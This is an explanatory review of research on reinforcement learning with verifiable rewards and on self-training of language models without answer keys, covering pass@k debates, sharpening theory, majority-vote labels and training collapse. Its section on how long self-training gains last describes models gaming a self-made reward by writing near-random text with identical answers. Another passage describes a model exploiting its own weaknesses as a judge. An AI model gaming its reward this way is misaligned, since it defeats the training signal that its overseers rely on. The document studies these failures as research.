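In the smallest case, with two steps and two outcomes per step, one round of the loop gives both steps the same new skill:

$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{1+\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

Starting from $\delta_1=\delta_2=0.2$, the formula gives these values:

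| Rounds completed | Each step correct | Final answer right | Right answers with wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| 1 | 69% | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 4% |
| 3 | 96% | 93% | 0.2% |

At the start, nearly a third of the kept attempts contain two wrong steps that cancel out. These attempts become rare because the model begins with a slight bias toward correct steps, and each round strengthens it. The assumption that mistakes are evenly spread matters because it rules out a model biased toward a particular wrong step that reliably leads to the right answer.

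Chang and colleagues prove that, for chains of any length, the model keeps improving if it starts above chance at every step. It also improves if one step starts at chance, because the other steps make a right answer more likely when that step is correct, so the filter keeps correct choices at that step more often than wrong ones. If two steps start at chance, the model does not improve. It guesses again at the second of these steps, so a right answer is equally likely whether or not the first guess was correct.

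The theory was tested on three small models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, whose weights were reset before they were trained on deliberately noisy solutions to toy tasks such as converting small decimal numbers to binary. Accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, because the models put extra probability on the steps that appeared most often in the training data. When accuracy on two steps was no better than chance, the models improved somewhat at the other steps, which the theory does not predict, but never came close to solving the task. Because the number of steps is fixed throughout, neither the theory nor the experiments prove that gains from training on short problems will carry over to longer ones.

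*Select and Improve* (2026) tests that spread more directly. Models were first trained on worked solutions and reached about 80% accuracy on problems with two to five steps. One version of the solutions used forward reasoning, another used backward reasoning, and a third used one of the two at random. After reinforcement learning, the models also reached about 80% on problems with six to nine steps. Beyond that, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, because each strategy suited only one of the two problem types tested. The models that had seen both strategies did better because they learned in training which one to use for each type, though the strategies themselves came from the worked solutions.

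### The base model at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) started a dispute about whether RLVR adds anything beyond this kind of selection. They compared models before and after RLVR at values of $k$ up to 1,024. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images.

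The trained models won when they had one attempt or a few. As $k$ grew, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on Qwen2.5-7B with problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and followed it over time:

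| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy on new problems nearly tripled to 28%, while the share the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about five points. The 28% was still far below the 69% that the base model could solve in 256 attempts, so training had not made everything the base model could do available in a single attempt.

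Results on individual problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a listed range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. Programming is a useful cross-check because a wrong program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Pass@k on mathematics counts correct answers reached by luck, so some researchers prefer CoT-Pass@K, which also requires a correct chain of reasoning.

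Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the trained model stays within the limits of its base model. Their results support this as a strong tendency better than as a strict limit. In their comparison of six algorithms, Reinforce++ scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on all three problem sets, though by no more than 0.6 points. Their evidence that the base model could easily have written the trained model's reasoning chains comes from only two AIME problems.

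### Why rare successes can disappear

The conditioning formula never lowers the probability of a correct attempt, so it can't explain why the base model does better at large $k$. Kim and colleagues offer an explanation based on shared parameters. Suppose a training batch contains one hard problem and several easier ones. If all eight attempts at the hard problem fail, only the easier problems change the parameters. That update can lower the chance of success on the hard problem, and nothing in the batch raises it again.

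Kim and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model had solved 78 of the problems in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts. After training, the model solved 65 of those 78 more than 128 times. The base model had solved another 18 problems only one to four times. After training, the model still solved 11 of those one to four times, and it no longer solved 3 of them at all. Three problems is a very small number, but they report the same pattern on the training set and with a 3-billion-parameter model.

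*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes the same weakness and proposes keeping the model close to its base distribution on problems where right answers are rare. Loss of variety also explains part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better at large $k$ but still trailed the base model.

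Kim and colleagues also tried a single round of the basic loop, fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model on up to eight of its own correct attempts per problem. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training problems but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on new problems, where the RLVR version of the same model reached 74.8%. When they fine-tuned the base model on the RLVR model's correct attempts instead, it reached 74.2%.

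They take this as evidence that RLVR produces good responses that were absent from the base model's distribution. The experiment does show that the RLVR model's attempts were much better training material, but they may have been rare in the base model rather than absent, and eight correct samples per problem would probably miss rare ones. RLVR also learns from wrong attempts and draws new samples as the model improves, which a single round of filtering doesn't do.

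### Does longer training extend the limit?

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs were too short. The best-known study supporting this reply is ProRL (2025), which later papers cite as showing that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. But in Yue and colleagues' own run, pass@256 fell as training continued, so any benefit must depend on how the longer run is set up.

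*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught the model to format its work usefully, while sustained training also modestly improved its reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 sampled attempts, so training clearly amplified an existing ability. These problems are a weak test of whether training can extend a model beyond what it could already solve, because the base model was right on 23.5% of single attempts at them.

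*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that even with ordinary RLVR, a model becomes able to solve a noticeable share of the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This happened both on problems like the training set and on a separate benchmark, but growing losses on other problems increasingly offset the gains. Restricting the updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Such problems can still provide a training signal, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail it eight times in a row about 92% of the time.

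The paper describes the newly solved problems as ones the base model "cannot reach at all", which is too strong. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has only about an even chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so sampling the same model again would switch some problems from unsolved to solved. The net change in pass@256 is better evidence, because chance switches in the two directions tend to cancel.

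Researchers disagree even about what a net increase shows. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report a run in which pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take these figures as proof that the knowledge was already in the base model. At 94.5%, the base model could already solve most of the problems, but the other side counts increases like the further 2.4 points as growth.

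*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tries to explain why the results conflict. It finds that training leaves the model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly improves performance on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend the range of problems the model can solve, but it also makes the model forget easier ones. Whether pass@k rises or falls depends on which effect is larger on the chosen test. In areas where the model has already trained heavily, forgetting can hide the gains.

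*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. The survey presents this as proof that the base model's latent ability strictly limits RLVR. But the proof doesn't rule out the route in the addition example, where the model can already solve some easier problems and learning from them makes the harder ones solvable.

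### Adding a curriculum and a teacher

The strongest reported gains at large $k$ come from a method that adds solutions written by a teacher model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions to problems near the limit of what it could solve, and ran GRPO on training problems of suitable difficulty.

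The curriculum raised average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH 500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely across models and benchmarks. It raised pass@256 by 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, more than the curriculum did, but lowered it by 18.2 points for Llama 3.1 on MATH 500.

These numbers should be read with some caution. The paper gives the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 63.9% on MATH 500 in one place, but elsewhere lists 46.1% as its pass@1 and 63.9% as its pass@2. Some of the starting scores also seem too low. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solves only 10% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, while Kim and colleagues measured 70% for a much smaller DeepSeek model on the same competition. Part of the improvement may therefore come from finishing answers within the length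 limit or formatting them properly. Because a teacher wrote some of the solutions, the result also doesn't show that a model can get past its limit by training only on its own attempts.

The teacher's role is easier to see in *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The teacher supplies every token of a solution, whereas an answer key supplies at most one bit. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored clearly higher than its base model at every $k$ they tested.

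To find out what the teacher was adding, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, but only for problems that the small model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH 500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the advantage over the base model disappeared at large $k$, much as it does with RLVR. The public DeepSeek version of the same small model, trained on about 800,000 outputs, kept its advantage at large $k$. On AIME 2025 it reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, against 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts.

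They conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge, and that better reasoning patterns alone are not enough. That may be right, but the two training sets also differed greatly in size. Their own set had at most 30,000 solutions, with up to four for each of up to 7,500 problems. A comparison with equal amounts of data would be more convincing.

### Small open models and frontier models

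These measurements on RLVR all come from fairly small models whose weights are public. Kim and colleagues used models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues used 7 to 8 billion, and Yue and colleagues went up to 32 billion. None of them tested the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders usually can't run the comparison on closed models, because it needs hundreds of attempts per problem from the model before reinforcement learning, and companies seldom release that version.

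The limits found in the small models do not necessarily apply to the large ones. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. They also suggest that models might find new strategies if they could act over many turns and learn from the results, instead of submitting one answer and receiving one grade. They argue that the pretrained model makes learning possible by keeping its attempts sensible, but also limits training, because almost anything far from what it would normally write is nonsense and earns no reward.

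## Training without an answer key

Answer keys run out when problems are new, or too hard for the people who would have to write the keys. A model can still sample attempts and retrain on some of them, but it then has to choose the attempts itself. At first sight this shouldn't help. Let $A$ be the right answers to a set of problems, $\theta$ the base model's parameters, and $\theta'$ the parameters after training on attempts that the model wrote and judged. Everything in the training set came from $\theta$ and some random sampling, so the *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

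$$I(A;\theta')\le I(A;\theta),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Retraining can lose information about the right answers, but it can't add any.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, but argue that the model is short of computation rather than information. The digits of a large number fully determine its prime factors, but finding those factors still takes work. A model may likewise contain knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract.

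Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, three endings are equally likely, and after B, one particular ending has a 90% chance. The most probable complete response starts with B, at 36%, compared with 20% for each response that starts with A. A model that always picks the most probable next token starts with A, so it never produces the most probable response. Computing the probability of a finished response is easy, but Huang and colleagues show that finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

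They call a process *sharpening* if it shifts a model toward responses with a high *self-reward*, a score computed from the model alone. The self-reward can be the response's probability, the grade the model gives it, or the share of the model's other attempts that end in the same answer. A sharpened model writes directly what it would otherwise have needed many attempts to find. In the example, once training raises the B response's probability above 50%, picking the most probable token each time is certain to produce it.

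This improves accuracy only if the responses that the model rates highly tend to be right. To test that, Huang and colleagues drew 50 attempts per problem and chose the most probable one. This beat a random attempt for every pairing of model and task, but the results were mixed when compared with picking the most probable token at each step. The method did worse when the model was weak or when the most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning, as happened with a version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Training on the chosen attempts raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 19% in relative terms on the MATH benchmark, but by only 2% on GSM8K. Both figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gain.

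### How many attempts sharpening needs

The theory uses the response's log-probability as the self-reward. Let $y^\star(x)$ be the most probable response to problem $x$ under the base model $\pi$. *Coverage* is the probability that the base model already gives to good responses, and Huang and colleagues measure the lack of it by

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

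If the best response has a probability of 1% on every problem, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100. A few problems where that probability is very low can dominate the average. If it is 50% on 99 out of 100 problems and one in a million on the last, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 10,000.

The basic procedure is to draw $N$ attempts at each of $n$ problems, keep the attempt with the highest self-reward, and fine-tune on the kept attempts. This is training on *best-of-N* samples. Call a model sharpened if it gives $y^\star$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. The main theorem is that, if the network can represent the best-of-N distribution at all, the procedure very probably yields a sharpened model once

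$$n\gtrsim\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\delta\,\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N\gtrsim\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta,$$

ignoring constant factors, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. The number of attempts per problem grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads off probabilities has a cost that grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$, although adjusting the number of attempts to each problem makes it cheaper.

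Exploration can remove this dependence on coverage. Best-of-N draws every attempt from the base model, so it finds the best response only if the base model happens to produce it. A reinforcement learning version adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses, and the number of samples it needs depends instead on how hard the family of models is to explore. The proof needs extra assumptions, including a margin: the best response must be more probable than every other by some fixed factor. In a simplified family of models with $d$ parameters, best-of-N can need a number of samples exponential in $d$, while exploration needs only a polynomial number.

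Real language models are far more complicated than that family. Even within it, exploration only helps training find the base model's highest-rated response more efficiently. If that response is wrong, the model becomes confidently wrong.

### The generation-verification gap

How well a model can judge its own attempts is something one can measure. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, do so by comparing the model's accuracy before and after its own judgments filter its attempts. Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$, and let a verifier $g$ give each attempt a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$. A function $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The reweighted model is

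$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\ \propto\ f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y)),$$

and the *generation-verification gap* is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose the model gets a problem right on 60% of attempts and, as verifier, passes 90% of the right attempts and 50% of the wrong ones. Right attempts then make up $0.54/(0.54+0.20)$, or 73%, of those that pass, so the gap is 13 points over the original 60%. If the model also passed 90% of the wrong attempts, the gap would be zero, even though it would still pass 90% of the right ones.

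Retraining doesn't reproduce the filtered attempts perfectly. If the new model's accuracy is within $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$ of the filtered accuracy, then one round gains at least

$$J(f_{t+1})-J(f_t)\ \ge\ \mathrm{gap}(f_t,f_t)-\varepsilon_{\text{update}}.$$

Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K and MATH for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model generated 128 responses per problem and judged each response once. Depending on the method, the model used the probability it gave to the word "Correct", reasoned first and then gave a score, or compared responses in pairs in a knockout tournament.

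With nearly all of these methods, the smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, had no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems. For larger models, the results depended on the method. When the model reasoned before giving a score, the *relative gap* rose steadily with pre-training compute. This measure divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement, so going from 60% to 73% counts as about a third. The plain gap showed no such trend, partly because strong models have less room to improve and make subtler mistakes. When one model judged another, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model being judged.

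The gain from filtering depends on the task as well as the model. On four-by-four Sudoku, where checking a grid is much easier than filling one in, only the largest models improved. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models did not improve because they had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked Sudoku grids. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, but filtering added less than one point.

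They then ran the loop repeatedly on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every size. Part of the first round's gain in the two smaller models came from putting answers in the required format.

The formula shows why the gap closes so quickly. If the weights are 0 or 1 and the model's verdicts stay the same, a second round changes nothing, because it multiplies the probabilities by $w$ again and $w^2=w$. Any wrong attempts the model approved in the first round remain. Later rounds can help only if training changes the model's verdicts or improves its attempts on other problems.

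Variety shrinks at the same time. Pass@k rose over the rounds for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, as it often does when training with an answer key. Song and colleagues suspect that the model fails to recognize rare right answers and filters them out. Combining several kinds of verdict helped a little. Qwen-2 72B had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points with one kind of verdict and 3.7 points when it kept only attempts that passed all three.

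### Recognizing facts without producing them

The near-zero gap on trivia seems to conflict with later work by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026). In *The Future of Facts*, they fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. In every model family, the models could tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could recall it unprompted. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. Current commercial models showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with recall catching up earlier on topics people write about more.

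The two findings are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues had the model choose among its own. A model that would recognize the name of the cure but never writes it gains nothing from filtering its own attempts. Supplying candidates from elsewhere might make this knowledge usable, but Davidson and colleagues ran no training loop to test that. They also found that after they changed a fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

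### Labels by majority vote

For problems with short answers, the most common self-reward is a vote. The model attempts a problem many times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. This works to the extent that right attempts agree with each other more than wrong ones do.

Take a problem where 50% of attempts give one answer, 40% give another, and 10% are scattered. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what training on the vote would do if each round reached its optimum. It would multiply the probability of every majority attempt by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the previous model, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. With a factor of 2, the shares change as follows:

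| Rounds | Most common answer | Runner-up | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

If the most common answer is right, accuracy rises from 50% to 97%. If the runner-up is right, accuracy falls from 40% to 2%. The rewards are identical in both cases, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. Training doesn't change the voted answer, so on this problem it only moves the accuracy of a single attempt to that of a vote by the base model.

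He et al. prove that the model's probabilities converge on its initial majority answer, assuming that this answer stays the majority and each update raises its share. The model ends up conditioned on that answer, just as training with an answer key conditions it on the correct one.

Drawing more attempts doesn't rescue the second case. With 64 attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote about four times in five, and with 1,000 it wins almost every time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general point for problems with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability $\rho$, the chance that a vote among $m$ attempts differs from the model's true favourite is at most

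$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

Sampling error therefore disappears quickly as $m$ grows, but error remains if the model's most likely answer is wrong. They add that nobody can generally detect this remaining error without outside information, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

Several methods are meant to make the labels more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) discards weak majorities. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights votes by the model's confidence in its steps, because plain voting often leads to confirmation bias. A strict threshold would sensibly discard the 50–40 problem, but it would keep a problem on which 80% of attempts make the same mistake.

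He et al. observed this hardening on individual problems, using a reward for confidence instead of a vote. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH 500. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

Training on wrong answers did not always lower accuracy on other problems, though. In another run, training on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong still raised accuracy on two competition benchmarks. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training it to give its most common answer more often can help where that answer is right, even while lowering accuracy on the training problems.

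### How long the gains last

A few rounds of filtering reveal little about what happens when a model keeps training on labels it made itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using the majority vote among the model's own answers as the label and updating the labels as the model changed. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On two of the three training sets, it also reached about the same peak accuracy on held-out competition problems, roughly double the base model's.

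The third training set was DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came before the model had gone through the collection once. The self-made reward jumped to its maximum as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximizes a voting reward because the attempts all agree. Training on MATH for more than two passes ended in a similar collapse.

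Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, stopping training early, worked because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, but finding that step required a small set of problems with correct answers. The second was to generate the labels once from the base model and never update them. This kept training stable with about the same gains, because fixed labels differ from problem to problem and the model is no longer rewarded for giving every problem the same answer. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen without an answer key by how strongly the base model's votes agreed. The model kept improving through three passes.

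He and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-reward, including votes and several measures of confidence. Changing the settings altered when the decline came but almost never prevented it. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. How it collapsed depended on the reward. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

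The number of training problems turned out to be important. Over 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable when it trained on 32 or 128 problems, but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on shared parameters. In his simplest model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the preference between them is

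$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, $v$ is a leaning shared by all problems, such as a fondness for a particular number, and $\lambda$ is the strength of its influence. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ collects the signal from every problem. With more problems, the individual preferences take longer to harden, which gives a small shared leaning more time to grow and take over. The model collapses above a critical size of about

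$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/s)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $s$ is the size of the random leaning at the start and $G$ is a quantity that shrinks as the model's initial confidence grows. A model that starts out confident can therefore train on more problems before it collapses.

Ding confirmed the formula in simulations. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared leaning prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory predicted this network's behaviour only roughly, and Ding didn't test a large language model.

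The size effect helps explain why *test-time reinforcement learning* is less prone to collapse. The method trains a model by majority vote on the questions it has to answer, which are usually few. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of one competition, AMC 2023, and accuracy rose and then held steady, both there and on AIME 2024. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 either. The model soon gave the same answer on every attempt at a problem, so all attempts earned the same reward and learning stopped. Its gains over a majority vote by the model before this training were limited, as one would expect if training mainly teaches the model to give its voted answer straight away.

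He and colleagues also trained seven models on votes and recorded when each collapsed, meaning the step at which almost none of its rewards were accurate. The models that collapsed latest also gained the most from ordinary training with true answers. They recommend this as an efficient way to test a base model without an answer key, but their own definition of reward accuracy requires comparing the rewards with the true answers.

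### Problems the model writes for itself

A model can also write the problems. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, prompt a model to produce mathematics questions, remove near-duplicates, and label the rest by majority vote. They report that training on the results improves the model's reasoning without any outside signal. The gain could be sharpening, so it doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, but nothing corrects the vote's errors before they enter the training set.

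Other systems train a proposer to write problems and a solver to answer them. In three that He and colleagues describe, R-Zero, SQLM and SeRL, the solver still learns from majority votes. R-Zero rewards the proposer for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident. This keeps the problems from becoming too easy, but it also steers training toward problems like the one in the table, where the most common answer has half the votes and may well be wrong.

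Absolute Zero, a system for programming tasks, also writes its own problems but doesn't rely on votes. It runs code to produce the reference answers and to test the solver's attempts. No person writes the problems or solutions, but the check is still external because a program's output doesn't depend on what the model predicts. The same approach works wherever a simple program can check an answer, for instance by evaluating a proposed integral numerically at a few points. Because a code interpreter stays equally reliable as the model changes, He and colleagues expect such outside checks to scale better than self-rewards.

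He and colleagues also had the model judge its own answers in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and used its verdicts as the reward. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. The verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. They group this method with the outside checks because the arithmetic is easy to verify, but the verdicts still came from the model, so the method depends on the model getting the arithmetic right.

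## What an answer check selects for

An outside answer key stays fixed as the model changes, while votes and self-grading can drift with the model, but the key covers only the final answer. Some researchers argue that this is enough to improve the reasoning too, because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn this argument into a theorem about GRPO and test it on a model with 32 billion parameters.

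### The theorem and its proof

Let $s$ be the share of a model's attempts at a problem that have sound chains. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that an attempt with a sound chain passes the answer check, and $\beta$ the chance that one with an unsound chain does. Wen and colleagues' main assumption is that $\alpha>\beta$, which they call logical coherence. They also assume that each group of attempts is large and includes both passes and failures.

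A sound chain always supports the correct answer, but $\alpha$ can be below 1 because the model may miscopy its result, run out of space before stating it, or write it in a form the checking program doesn't recognize. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic checks, reports that rule-based programs for mathematics accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average.

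Each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, so in a large group the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are close to

$$\mu=s\alpha+(1-s)\beta,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

GRPO gives an attempt with reward $r$ the advantage $(r-\mu)/\sigma$. Sound chains have an average reward of $\alpha$ and unsound ones $\beta$, so their average advantages are

$$\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma}=-\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

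If $\alpha>\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative, so each update, on average, makes sound chains more likely and unsound ones less likely. Wen and colleagues conclude that $s$ rises throughout training.

For example, suppose 30% of the chains are sound, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2. Then $\mu$ is 0.41, and the average advantage is about 1.00 for sound chains and −0.43 for unsound ones. But an unsound chain that reaches the right answer gets an advantage of 1.20, the same as a sound chain that does. The average for unsound chains is negative only because four out of five of them fail the check.

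Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same algebra for checkers that make mistakes. They define $J$ as the rate at which good responses pass minus the rate at which bad ones pass. If a "good" response is one with a sound chain, $J$ is $\alpha-\beta$. In their model of GRPO, good responses come to dominate when $J$ is positive and bad ones when it is negative. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python programming and corrupted the rewards at chosen rates, accuracy on held-out problems switched from rising to falling as $J$ crossed zero.

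The only fact about soundness that the proof uses is that sound chains pass more often, so it works just as well for any other property that divides the attempts into two groups. Wen and colleagues use it this way to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. Long chains reach the right answer more often than short ones on average, so by the same argument GRPO favours length. They suggest this may also be why reasoning models overthink simple problems. An answer check therefore selects for any property that correlates with right answers, not just soundness.

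An answer check may not select for soundness at all if the model doesn't rely on its written steps. When the model reaches the same answer whatever it writes, sound and unsound chains pass equally often, so $\alpha=\beta$ and the average push on soundness is zero. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks and found conditions close to this on some of them. On 18 tasks, cutting the chain short had little effect on the trained model's answer. On the tasks where chains scored lowest on both of the study's measures, training the model to answer without a chain worked about as well as training it with one.

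### Chains before and after RLVR

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that also requires a correct chain of reasoning. They use it to argue that base models catch up at large $k$ because they reach some right answers through flawed chains.

Some of the published attempts show how this happens. One AIME 2024 problem is to find the chance that an octagon with randomly coloured red and blue corners can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct numbers are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model still got the right answer. On a geometry problem from the same competition, it set up a calculation with wrong numbers, skipped the working and stated the correct result, 104. It may have memorised that answer during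 pre-training.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, on five benchmarks with $k$ up to 1,024. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every $k$ on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is the stronger evidence because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

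The other three benchmarks gave less support. On MATH 500 and AMC 2023 the trained model differed little from the base model, which could already produce a correct solution within a few attempts. On Minerva it did not improve on the base model. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training set had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They add that a failure to generalize doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the training problems. The gains on AIME don't confirm the theorem either, since those problems also fall outside the training set.

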